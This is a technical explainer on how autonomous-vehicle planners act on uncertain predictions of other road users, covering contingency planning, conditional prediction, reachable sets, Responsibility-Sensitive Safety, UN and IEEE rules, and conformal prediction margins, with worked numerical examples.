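Cho and colleagues' results offer some support for keeping at least a narrow forecast. On high-risk scenes, adding the clearance prediction and correction to a model that already referred to specific road users reduced the collision rate within 5 s from 12.0% to 9.7%. Collisions were counted as overlaps between the planned path and recorded traffic, which could not react to the vehicle.

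In closed-loop simulation, Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model without this correction, had at-fault collisions in 8.4% of 913 scenes, compared with 10.5% for GroundAct, which has 3.9 billion parameters. The models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison does not show how much the forecast itself helps. GroundAct's correction also fails when a pedestrian hidden at planning time steps out afterwards, because the reasoning could not have referred to someone who was not yet visible to the cameras.

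## How a planner acts on each kind of prediction

A planner has to choose one path for the ego vehicle, however uncertain its forecasts are. The predicted traits of other drivers affect the gaps it leaves and the reactions it expects from them. Maneuver probabilities determine which scenarios it plans for. Predicted trajectories let it check a path for collisions at each moment.

### Gaps, scenarios and collision checks

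Suppose the ego vehicle is about to move in front of another car while both travel at 20 m/s. If the ego vehicle then brakes hard and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later, the car behind travels 20 m farther than the ego vehicle before stopping. If that driver is distracted and reacts after 2.5 s, the car travels 50 m farther than the ego vehicle (reaction times chosen for illustration). An estimate of the driver's attention can therefore change the gap the planner should require by 30 m.

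Maneuver predictions keep the number of scenarios manageable. Three nearby cars with three possible maneuvers each make 27 combinations, and the planner can use their probabilities to choose which ones to simulate in full. But even a correct maneuver label doesn't show that a gap is safe. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a car at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and a classifier correctly predicts that the car ahead will turn off. To make the turn, its driver slows to 5 m/s at 2 m/s², which takes 5 s. If the ego vehicle relied on the label and kept its speed, it would hit the other car after about 4.5 s, before that car had left the road.

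Given a predicted trajectory, the planner can place the outlines of both vehicles on the map at each time step and reject any path on which they overlap. Two paths may cross safely if the vehicles reach the crossing point at different times. When positions are uncertain, the check gives a probability of collision. If the predicted gap is 3 m with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, there is about a 2.3% chance that the vehicles will overlap. *Efficient Computation of Collision Probabilities for Safe Motion Planning* (Blake, Bordallo and colleagues, 2018) presents fast ways to calculate this risk for a whole candidate path.

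A planner checks for collisions only against the predicted futures it receives. If the predictor passes on only the most likely trajectory for a car at a junction, a right turn, the planner finds no conflict and the ego vehicle pulls out, even though the car might go straight on.

### What 99% is worth at the junction

The approaching car is signalling right and slowing down, which gave a probability of about 0.99 that it will turn. Let $p$ be the probability that it goes straight on, and assume for now that pulling out in front of it would then cause a crash. If a crash costs 10,000 times as much as waiting, pulling out has the lower expected cost only when

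$$p\times 10{,}000 < 1,\qquad\text{that is, } p<\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

With $p=0.01$, the expected cost of pulling out is 100 times the cost of waiting, so the ego vehicle should wait.

The assumed ratio of 10,000 between the cost of a crash and the cost of a delay is probably too low. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a 4 s delay costs about 2 cents, and 10,000 times that is only about $220. If a crash costs $20,000, risking one to avoid the delay is worthwhile only when its probability is below about one in 900,000.

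However, a driver who goes straight on may brake in time. If 90% of such drivers did, the limit would rise to 1 in 1,000, which is still ten times stricter than the estimate allows. If 99% did, the limit would be 1 in 100 and the decision would be close. But the ego vehicle would then be relying on another driver's emergency braking, which has its own drawbacks, especially if another car is following closely.

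More evidence could justify pulling out. The odds of a turn are about 90 to 1 and need to reach 9,999 to 1, so the new evidence would have to be about 111 times as likely before a turn as before a straight pass. The system's engineers would also need a reason to trust a probability that extreme. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 10,000 cases, they would need about 30,000 comparable cases in which it never happened. That is more cases than the Argoverse 2 test set contains across all kinds of maneuvers.

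### Creeping forward before committing

The ego vehicle can also gather evidence before it commits. Suppose its front is 2 m short of the approaching car's path, and it creeps forward at 0.5 m/s. After 3 s it has moved 1.5 m, and it can still stop before reaching the path because its stopping distance at that speed is little more than 10 cm.

By then, a car still travelling at 14 m/s is 8 m from the junction. To slow to 5 m/s for the turn, it would have to brake at more than 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. The planner can rule out a normal turn and let the car pass.

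The opposite inference, that a slowing car will turn, is weaker. A car that has slowed to 9 m/s is 15.7 m from the junction, but its driver could still release the brake and go straight on, reaching the junction in less than 2 s. The ego vehicle therefore has to keep waiting until the car steers into the side road, after a little over 5 s. If nearly every turning car shows this change of heading, but only one in 1,000 cars going straight does (an invented figure), the odds of a turn rise from 90:1 to about 90,000:1, which meets the limit.

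Creeping saves time because the ego vehicle is further forward and already rolling when it commits. If this saves a fifth of the cost of waiting, creeping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a crash by less than 1 in 50,000. The added risk may not be zero, because the approaching driver may swerve, thinking the ego vehicle is pulling out.

### One path for every future

The simplest planners prepare only for the most likely future. Sometimes the predictor has already discarded the others. Brown and colleagues, for example, found intention models that assign a probability of 1 to a single maneuver. Planning for one future saves computation, and it works when the alternatives would call for the same path. At the junction, it would cause a crash in about one case in 100 unless the other driver avoided it.

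A planner can instead minimise the expected cost over all the predicted futures $Y_i$:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_{\tau}\sum_i p(Y_i)\,c(\tau,Y_i)$$

Here $\tau$ is a candidate path for the ego vehicle and $c$ is its cost in a given future, which combines collisions, discomfort and delay. This is the junction calculation applied to many paths and futures. It can account for an unlikely but serious danger only if the probabilities are accurate. If the predictor gave "straight on" a probability of 0.00005 when the true figure was 0.01, the planner would pull out. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) warn in *RACP* that the probabilities from prediction models are usually poor and that relying on them entirely could lead to collisions.

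Another approach is to limit the probability of a collision and choose the cheapest path within that limit. In the version that Mustafa and colleagues describe, the limit applies at each time step $k$:

$$P\big(\lVert x_k-o_k\rVert\le r\big)\le\varepsilon$$

A planner can require that, at each time step $k$, the probability of the ego vehicle's position $x_k$ being within a safety distance $r$ of the other vehicle's position $o_k$ is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ and 40 time steps, the risk over the whole path can still reach 4% if the dangerous steps belong to different possible futures. *Probabilistically Safe Motion Planning to Avoid Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Motion Patterns*, by Aoude, Luders and colleagues, presents a real-time planner that guarantees such a per-step limit around vehicles with uncertain motion, provided the model of that motion is correct.

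A probability limit also ignores how bad a collision would be. A 0.05% chance of clipping a parked car's mirror and a 0.05% chance of hitting a cyclist are both within a limit of 0.1%. Some planners therefore multiply the probability of a collision by its severity. Others use conditional value at risk, the average penalty in the worst few per cent of outcomes. At the junction, pulling out has a 1% chance of a penalty of 10,000. The average penalty is 100 across all outcomes but 2,000 across the worst 5%, so conditional value at risk gives the rare crash much more weight.

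### Choosing a policy by simulation

The methods so far treat the other vehicles' futures as fixed while the planner compares paths. In *MPDM*, Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues proposed multipolicy decision-making, in which the planner simulates how every vehicle would react. A policy is a small driving program, such as "follow this lane" or "change to the left lane", that responds to other cars as it runs.

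In the main example, a car tries to overtake a slow vehicle by moving in front of a faster car in the next lane. If the planner assumes the faster car will keep its speed, the lane change looks impossible. In the simulation, the faster car slows down to make room, so the lane change becomes an option.

The original version assumed that the planner already knew each driver's likeliest policy. Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Multipolicy decision-making for autonomous driving via changepoint-based behavior prediction*, added an estimate of it. Their system works as follows:

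1. It divides the last 30 s of each nearby car's motion into segments, each of which fits one policy. The latest segment gives a probability for each policy that the car might now be following.
2. It draws combinations that assign one policy to each car.
3. For each policy open to the ego vehicle and each combination, it simulates the next 10 s of traffic in steps of 0.25 s.
4. It scores each simulation, averages the scores according to the probabilities of the combinations, and selects the ego vehicle's best policy.

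The system repeats this about once a second, while the selected policy controls the car about 30 times a second. The design can include all three levels of prediction. The policies are maneuvers, the simulation turns them into trajectories, and each policy can have parameters for driving style, such as how hard the driver accelerates. In the tests, however, Galceran and colleagues used one fixed set of parameters.

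On 67 recorded tracks, the system identified the correct policy with over 85% accuracy once it had seen half of the maneuver, but it did poorly when it had seen less than 30%. Galceran and colleagues then tested the complete system in simulation and on a real road, in a passing scenario with two other cars. The ego vehicle waited behind a slow car until the second car began to leave the middle lane, then moved into that lane and overtook the slow car.

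In the simulated version, using only the likeliest combination changed the decision in 3% of cases, compared with simulating every combination. Adding combinations that were nearly as likely removed all the errors. Simulating a fixed number of the likeliest combinations changed 6% of decisions, oddly more than using just one. These percentages come from a single scenario, so they are weak evidence for how many futures a planner needs in general, but they suggest that planning for only one future goes wrong when others are almost as likely.

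The score in this test had four parts: distance to the goal, closeness to the right lane, sharpness of steering, and distance to the end of a dead-end lane. None measured collisions. Safety depended on the individual policies, which Galceran and colleagues had designed to avoid collisions, and on a check that excluded unsafe lane changes.

The simulated drivers are also well-behaved. Cunningham and colleagues keep uncertainty manageable by assuming that other drivers "will make reasonable, safe decisions". In such a simulation, the faster car makes room because it is programmed to, but a real driver may close the gap instead.

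Galceran and colleagues added a test to detect vehicles whose behaviour fits none of the policies. It correctly flagged two bicycles crossing from the pavement and a bus making a wide turn, although the ego vehicle did not yet drive more cautiously in response. The simulations keep each driver's policy fixed, except that a driver who completes a lane change returns to lane following, so they cannot account for a driver who changes plans halfway through. Haggenmiller and Olson's *Monte-Carlo Policy-Tree Decision Making* partly addresses this problem by searching a tree of successive policies.

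Multipolicy decision-making has reached commercial use. May Mobility's *Autonomy at Scale* (2023) describes it as the basis of the company's driving software and contrasts it with "early commitment", where engineers fix the decision logic before the vehicle encounters a situation.

### Plans that branch

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 14 m/s towards a crossroads 60 m ahead, and there is a 2% chance that an oncoming car will turn left across its path. A planner that commits to a single path has to either slow down for the turning car or carry on and accept the risk. But the ego vehicle needs only about 33 m to stop at a moderate 3 m/s², so it can hold its speed for almost 2 s, watch the other car, and still stop comfortably before the crossroads.

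A contingency plan represents this option. It has one shared first segment, followed by a separate branch for each predicted future. Hardy and Campbell (2013), in *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, developed a planner that optimises several such paths for driving close to vehicles with unknown intentions. Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021), in *LookOut*, choose the first segment by minimising

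$$\max_i c(\tau_{0:t_b},Y_i)+\sum_i p(Y_i)\,\min_{\tau_{t_b:T}}c(\tau_{t_b:T},Y_i)$$

where $t_b$ is the time at which the plan branches and $T$ is the end of the planning horizon. The first term scores the shared segment against its worst predicted future, however unlikely. The second gives each future its own best continuation and weights the costs by probability. In expected-cost planning, one continuation has to serve every future.

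*LookOut* considers about 240 first segments of a plan, with about 260 continuations each, and compares them across 15 joint predictions of what all the road users will do. Cui and colleagues also trained the predictor to produce futures that require different plans from the ego vehicle, so that the 15 futures wouldn't differ only in details such as a distant car's choice of lane.

They tested the system in closed-loop simulations of about 18 s, based on difficult scenes from real driving. The other vehicles replayed their recorded motion until the ego vehicle's actions changed the situation, and then reacted. The table shows the effect of changing one part at a time.

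| Version | Simulations with a collision | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 7.93% | 62.7 m |
| All futures given equal probability | 9.15% | 60.2 m |
| Predictor not trained for futures that need different plans | 10.98% | 68.8 m |
| Single path with the lowest expected cost | 12.80% | 55.9 m |

Contingency planning reduced collisions by 38% compared with planning a single path, and the ego vehicle also travelled farther. Replacing the planner had a larger effect than discarding the probabilities. The published collision rates are all consistent with a total of 164 simulations. That would mean 13 collisions with contingency planning and 21 with a single path, so chance may explain part of the difference. The comparison also favours the contingency planner because Cui and colleagues had trained the predictor to work with it.

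The main weakness of contingency planning is its assumption that the ego vehicle will have identified which future is happening by the branching time $t_b$. In *LookOut*, the shared segment lasts 1 s. At the junction, the approaching car's predicted positions for turning and going straight are less than a metre apart after 1 s, so the ego vehicle would not yet have identified which path the car is taking. If it then took the branch for "turns right", it could pull out in front of a car going straight on.

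Branching later is safer but reduces the benefit of branching, because the shared segment has to suit every future for longer. Mustafa and colleagues describe methods that calculate in advance the latest time at which the other driver's intention could become clear. These methods assume the worst behaviour from the other driver and barely work with more than one vehicle. Mustafa and colleagues' own planner updates the probability of each intention based on what the other car does, and uses the new probabilities each time it plans. It also includes a measure of risk that lets engineers adjust the balance between caution and progress.

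Frequent replanning helps because the ego vehicle drives only the first part of each plan. *LookOut* makes a new plan every 0.1 s. But replanning can't restore an option that the ego vehicle has already lost. At the crossroads, the ego vehicle has to start braking within about 2 s, whether or not the oncoming driver's intention is clear by then.

### When every path looks unsafe

The crossroads example shows how a cautious rule can stop traffic. Suppose 95% of drivers about to turn left show some sign of it, such as moving their front wheels, before the ego vehicle has to decide. If the ego vehicle sees no sign, the probability of a turn falls from 2% to about 0.1%. That is still ten times the limit from the junction calculation, so the ego vehicle would brake for a car that almost certainly isn't going to turn.

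In dense traffic, a planner may find no acceptable path, which Mustafa and colleagues call the "frozen robot" problem. Trautman and Krause analysed it in 2010 for robots moving through crowds. The further ahead a robot predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy, until these areas cover every path forward and the robot stops. Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person separately, however accurately, would not solve this, because people get through crowds by making room for one another.

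The same thing can happen on a motorway ramp. At 72 km/h, the aggressive drivers from the Intelligent Driver Model example keep gaps of 22 m. A 5 m car in the middle of such a gap would have 8.5 m in front and 8.5 m behind, a distance it covers in less than half a second. If the planner assumes that nobody will react, it rejects every gap and the ego vehicle stops at the end of the ramp, where it is exposed to traffic from behind and has to merge from a standstill. Human drivers begin to move over, and another driver usually drops back to let them in.

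A planner can avoid freezing by accepting more risk or by accounting for how its own movements change what others do. The second option requires conditional prediction.

### Predicting the response to a plan

A conditional predictor takes a possible path for the ego vehicle as an extra input and predicts what the other vehicles will do if the ego vehicle follows it. The planner can use it to predict how the driver behind will probably respond if the ego vehicle merges now, then run it again for a later merge.

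Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained such a model on 19 million scenes from 18 years of driving. In training, they usually gave the model one vehicle's actual future path and had it predict the other vehicles' movements for the next 15 s. The same network could also predict without this path, so they could measure how much it helped. Providing it reduced the average error of the six most likely trajectories, weighted by probability, from 3.49 m to 3.14 m, or about 10%. The error of the best of the six trajectories fell by only 3%.

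These averages are small partly because most pairs of vehicles hardly affect each other. The difference can be large for a pair that does interact. In one scene, the model gave a car a high probability of crossing an intersection, but when the model was also given the other car's path, it predicted that the first car would yield. Tolstaya and colleagues also used the size of such changes to find the vehicles that matter most to the ego vehicle. When the input was limited to a few vehicles, up to about four, the model predicted the ego vehicle's path better with vehicles chosen this way than with the nearest ones.

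Their model cannot distinguish one car reacting to another from two cars reacting to the same thing. In another scene, two cars in parallel lanes slow down because the traffic light changes. The model uses one car's braking to predict the other's, which is reasonable for prediction. But if the ego vehicle braked while the light was green, the car beside it would have no reason to slow down.

### Seeing a gap taken and taking it

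In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue that conditional predictors are dangerous for planning because they treat the ego vehicle's planned path like a path observed in recorded data. The recorded drivers chose their paths in response to what others did, so a driver pulling out is evidence that somebody had made room, but the ego vehicle's own decision to pull out is not.

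As an invented example, suppose 1,000 recordings that look the same at the start show a car waiting at a side road while another approaches. In 200 of them, the approaching driver slows during the next second to let the waiting car out, and the waiting driver then pulls out in 180. In the other 800, the waiting driver pulls out anyway in 20. The approaching driver therefore slowed first in 180 of the 200 recordings in which the waiting car pulled out, so a conditional predictor given the plan "pull out after one second" will give a 90% probability that the other driver slows first. But the other driver can't see the plan before the ego vehicle moves, so the plan can't cause that slowing. The correct probability that the other driver makes room is 20%, plus the share of drivers who brake only once the ego vehicle starts to move.

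In the notation of causal inference, the conditional predictor estimates $p(Y_{\text{other}}\mid Y_{\text{ego}})$, while the planner needs $p(Y_{\text{other}}\mid do(Y_{\text{ego}}))$. The $do$ means the ego vehicle follows the path $Y_{\text{ego}}$ regardless of how others behave.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference by simulating a robot car and a car driven by a model of a human, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. The robot then accelerates hard to 10 m/s. If the human did not brake, the cars would reach the crossing point within about 0.2 s of each other. According to the conditional distribution, the human always yields and the cars never collide. But when the robot carries out the plan in 10,000 simulations, the human sometimes fails to yield, and otherwise often begins braking much later than predicted.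 The simulated human's acceleration varies randomly by a very large amount, with a standard deviation of 4 m/s², so the example shows that the error can hide collisions but not how often this would happen on real roads.

They also tested Trajectron++, a neural network that takes the ego vehicle's path as an input, on nuScenes. They split the 6 s path into three parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of other vehicles during the first 2 s. The later parts should not help, because other drivers can't react to movements that haven't happened yet. The original network processes the path one step at a time and also uses a summary of the whole path. The corrected version omits the summary. The table gives the average reduction in final position error.

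| Part of the ego vehicle's path | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 3.3 cm | 1.6 cm |
| 2–4 s | 1.2 cm | 0.0 cm |
| 4–6 s | 1.1 cm | 0.0 cm |

About 40% of the original network's improvement came from movements that had not yet happened. The amounts are tiny on average, but Tang and colleagues expect the harm to be concentrated in the few scenes where vehicles interact strongly. Using future information makes predictions of recorded traffic more accurate, so a benchmark would not reveal the problem. The original network has the better negative log-likelihood, 1.61 compared with 1.77.

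### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to remove the summary of the whole path. Another is to train a joint model of all the vehicles, then set the ego vehicle's actions to the planned ones, one step at a time, while the model predicts how the others respond. This method suits models that already generate motion step by step, such as MotionLM. Banijamali, Rohani and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction by Anticipation*, also condition their predictions on actions, and treat drivers as responding partly to the motion they expect from others.

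The repair can remove real reactions along with the false ones when drivers anticipate a lane change. A driver who sees the ego vehicle's indicator may slow down before the ego vehicle starts to move over. If the model has no indicator input, the later lane change is its only evidence of that signal. Adding the indicator to the inputs would solve this.

Step-by-step processing also doesn't fix the traffic-light example. Both cars brake at about the same time, so even without information from the future, the model can still learn that one car's braking leads to the other's. The model needs the light's state as an input, and other common causes may be harder to observe.

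Recordings also contain few examples of unusual plans, so the predicted response to such a plan is partly a guess. A planner that searches thousands of paths for the best-scoring one may choose a path that scores well because the model wrongly predicts that everyone will yield. Tang and colleagues propose a detector that flags plans unlike those in the training data. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest a similar check that first calculates how likely a driver in that situation would be to take the proposed path.

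The planner can also limit how much it relies on the predicted response. On the ramp, it might use a conditional prediction to choose a promising gap, signal, and move towards the edge of its lane. It would cross the line only after the driver behind had begun to drop back, and would keep enough room to brake on the ramp until then. If the prediction were wrong, the ego vehicle would only miss the gap, provided it had kept that room and the driver behind did not close the gap again after it had crossed.

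## Safety margins that do not rest on the most likely future

A vehicle that merges based on a forecast needs room to brake if the forecast is wrong, but the forecast can't determine how much. Some safety methods therefore calculate the region of road the other car could occupy within stated limits on its behaviour, instead of predicting its trajectory. If the ego vehicle's path stays out of that region, the two cars won't collide as long as the other driver stays within those limits, even if the driver does something unlikely.

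Engineers also use such limits because testing alone cannot prove that a car is safe enough. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and suggests that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a change to the planning software would require driving them again.

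### Everywhere a car could be

A reachable set contains all the positions a vehicle could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its motion. For example, a car moving at 14 m/s that can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s² will travel at most $14t+\tfrac12\cdot3t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds. It will travel at least $14t-\tfrac12\cdot8t^2$ metres for $t$ up to 1.75 s, when the hardest braking would bring it to a stop, and at least 12.25 m for any longer time.

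| Time | Shortest distance travelled | Longest distance travelled | Width of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 m | 15.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 2 s | 12.25 m | 34 m | 21.75 m |
| 3 s | 12.25 m | 55.5 m | 43.25 m |
| 4 s | 12.25 m | 80 m | 67.75 m |

These distances describe one point on the car, so a planner has to add the car's length. Because the set grows very quickly, it includes both turning right and going straight on at the junction, whether the driver brakes early or late.

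The set of positions a car could reach also grows sideways. A car that could accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² would be a full lane over in less than a second. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, Koschi (2021) points out that an ego vehicle avoiding every position other vehicles could physically reach could not even pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road.

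### What traffic rules remove

Koschi starts with every physically possible future and removes those that traffic rules forbid, such as reversing, leaving the road, moving into a lane for oncoming traffic, and cutting in without leaving the ego vehicle a safe distance. The method still allows for drivers exceeding the speed limit by up to 20%, because many drivers speed. If the engineers forget a rule, the set of futures is larger than necessary, which wastes time but does not make the vehicle less safe.

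At the junction, the speed rule alone reduces the gap the ego vehicle needs. With a limit of 50 km/h, the approaching car may reach 16.7 m/s, so it travels at most 48.8 m in 3 s, compared with 55.5 m without the rule. The ego vehicle needs 4 s to join the road, so it can pull out if the approaching car is more than about 66 m away, plus an allowance for the length of the cars. The required distance would be 80 m without the speed rule and 56 m with a constant-speed prediction. In the example the car is 50 m away, so the ego vehicle waits. The indicator makes no difference, since going straight on is legal with the indicator on.

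When a driver breaks a rule, the software relaxes that rule for that driver. If it detects a car doing 70 km/h where the limit is 50, it raises the top speed it allows for that car from 1.2 to 1.5 times the limit, which is the observed ratio plus a margin of 0.1. If a car has left the road, the software drops the assumption that this car will stay on it. These corrections take effect only from the next planning cycle, so they can't undo an earlier plan that was safe only if the driver obeyed the rule.

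Koschi ran the prediction in a BMW during four drives between Unterschleißheim and Munich in March 2019. The software had to raise its acceleration limit for 0.03% of the moving motor vehicles it processed and its speeding allowance for 0.21%. It also had to raise the acceleration limit in 7% of pedestrian cases, and in 31% of cyclist cases it dropped the assumption that the cyclist would stay on the permitted lanes. Koschi attributes most of these corrections to noisy measurements and incomplete maps. In support of this, one motor vehicle appeared to accelerate or brake at more than 14 m/s², which is beyond what an ordinary car's tyres allow.

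In earlier tests on recordings of 1,074 vehicles, the true path always lay inside the predicted set. This is good evidence that the limits are not badly wrong, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 360.

### A way out, checked before each step

Since the sets soon cover the whole road, a planner can't require its entire plan to avoid them. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already checked plans against such sets during test drives. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, a paper that Koschi co-wrote and reprints, check only the start of each plan and add an escape route:

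1. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory several seconds long, usually based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier computes the legal reachable set of every road user nearby.
3. It checks the first part of the proposal, 0.6 s in their tests. It then looks for a fail-safe trajectory that continues from there, avoids all the sets, and ends at a standstill somewhere the car may stop, so not in the middle of a junction.
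4. If both parts pass, the car drives the first part. If not, it keeps to the last plan that passed, including that plan's fail-safe trajectory if necessary.

The guarantee works by induction. The car starts parked, which is safe. From then on, it always has either a newly checked escape route or the previous one, which remains free as long as everyone else follows the rules. Pek and colleagues call this property "legal safety", meaning that the car does not cause accidents, though others can still crash into it.

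The method was tested by replaying real traffic recorded by a BMW. Each scene used three planners. One of them ignored all other road users, to imitate a learned planner that does not yet avoid collisions.

The first scene was a left turn across a cycle lane and oncoming traffic. With all three planners, the verifier held the car at the junction until a cyclist had passed and the car could complete the turn before the oncoming car arrived. With the planner that ignored other road users, the car approached too fast and had to brake at up to 6 m/s², but it stood still for less than 2 s.

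In the second scene, a pedestrian looking at a phone walked along the pavement and then stepped into the road. The fail-safe trajectory slowed the car in time. Over the scene, the car averaged 6.36 m/s with the planner that ignored everyone and 6.09 m/s with one of the normal planners, so the verifier had not slowed it excessively.

Two things weaken the pedestrian scene as evidence. Crossing there was illegal, so the standard rules would have removed it from the set, but Pek and colleagues relaxed the rules for this pedestrian because the person seemed inattentive. The car's safety therefore depended on a judgement about attention, which is a prediction of general behaviour. The road users were also recorded, so they could not react to the car.

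Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, tested a similar method on a real car in 127 experiments. In one series, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and weaving paths while a foam car stood in the lane. In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the real car swerved onto the shoulder. No experiment ended in a collision, although these scenes were much simpler than city traffic.

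### A following distance with an argument behind it

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an interpretation of the legal duty of care that uses formulas for safe distances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They accept that no car can rule out every accident, since a car boxed in on all sides can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. They want the ego vehicle never to cause an accident and to be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

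For one car following another, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a_{\max}$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time. After that, the rear car brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

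The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake, so the gap is

$$10+0.25+\frac{21^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}\approx 10+0.25+55.1-25\approx 40\text{ m}$$

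For comparison, the Intelligent Driver Model's steady gaps at this speed were 34 m for a normal driver and 22 m for an aggressive one. Most of the 40 m gap comes from the assumption that the leader brakes twice as hard as the follower. If the ego vehicle could reliably brake at 6 m/s², the gap would shrink to 22 m.

RSS has similar rules for sideways distances, and it prescribes a response, such as braking, when a distance becomes too short. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the result as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively. It notes that the boundary between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

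Pek and Althoff object that RSS lacks a formal specification and relies on other drivers following common sense. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers the first objection by formalising RSS in a theorem prover and proving that its rules for distance along the road prevent collisions. The second objection still holds, but it applies to any method that assumes limits on other drivers' behaviour, including Pek and Althoff's own. The proof also depends on the braking rates assumed in the formula, and a car can't brake at 4 m/s² on ice.

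### Limits in standards and regulations

The engineering body IEEE has tried to settle which assumptions a safety model must contain. Its standard 2846 covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). IEEE contrasts this with theoretical worst cases, such as the car ahead suddenly braking as hard as it can, or a pedestrian leaping sideways into the road at any moment.

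The standard lists the quantities that need a limit in each of a set of common situations. When the ego vehicle follows another vehicle, the model must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead. When another vehicle follows the ego vehicle, the list includes the following driver's response time, maximum acceleration and minimum braking. At junctions, it includes how quickly others may change direction. A separate list covers road users who may be hidden. The 2022 overview gives these limits as symbols, without values. IEEE later added a guide to choosing the values and lists a 2025 amendment to the standard.

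UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, does contain numbers. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if three conditions hold. The other vehicle must keep a constant speed, slower than the ego vehicle's. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before its front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. At that moment, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed $v_{\text{rel}}$) must satisfy

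$$\text{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\cdot 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.35 s delay needs that gap to slow by 10 m/s (3.5 m before it brakes and 8.3 m while braking). If the other car cuts in 11 m ahead, this rule does not require the system to avoid the collision.

German rules allow a system to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that figure instead of 8 m/s² increases the RSS gap in the example from 40 m to 45 m.

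A broader UN regulation, for vehicles that drive themselves entirely, was close to entering into force in early December 2026. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the package as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would then enter into force at once for countries that had neither objected nor opted to wait.

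The draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. It requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and document a case that their vehicles are safe. A manufacturer whose case assumes limits on how other drivers behave will have to justify the numbers it chose.

All these limits stand in for predictions at one of the three levels:

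| Fixed limit | Source | Prediction it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers exceed the speed limit by at most 20% | Koschi | General behaviour: how fast this driver likes to go |
| A following driver reacts within a maximum time | IEEE 2846 | General behaviour: whether this driver is paying attention |
| Nobody moves into a lane for oncoming traffic | Koschi | Maneuver: whether this driver will overtake |
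| A car that cuts in is visible for 0.72 s and keeps its speed | UN Regulation 157 | Maneuver: when a lane change starts and how it proceeds |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s² | German rules | Trajectory: where the car will stop |

With a fixed limit on assumed driver behaviour, the ego vehicle does not need to predict each driver's behaviour correctly, but it is protected only against drivers who stay within the limit. A maximum response time of 1 s does not cover a distracted driver who reacts after 2.5 s. If engineers choose 2.5 s instead, the ego vehicle has to plan as if every driver were distracted.

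### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction takes the size of the margin from data instead of rules. It works with any predictor, including a neural network whose stated probabilities are unreliable. To put a margin around predicted positions 3 s ahead, engineers proceed as follows:

1. They set aside recorded cases that the predictor did not see in training, for example 99 of them.
2. In each case they measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
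3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. For $n$ cases and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the rank is $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
4. If that error is 3.2 m, they draw a circle with a radius of 3.2 m around every new prediction.

The circle has at least a 90% chance of containing the car's true position. This assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that any order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

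To cover a whole trajectory, engineers can score each case by its largest error at any time step. A separate 90% circle for each step would not guarantee 90% coverage of the whole trajectory, because the car could leave a different circle in different cases.

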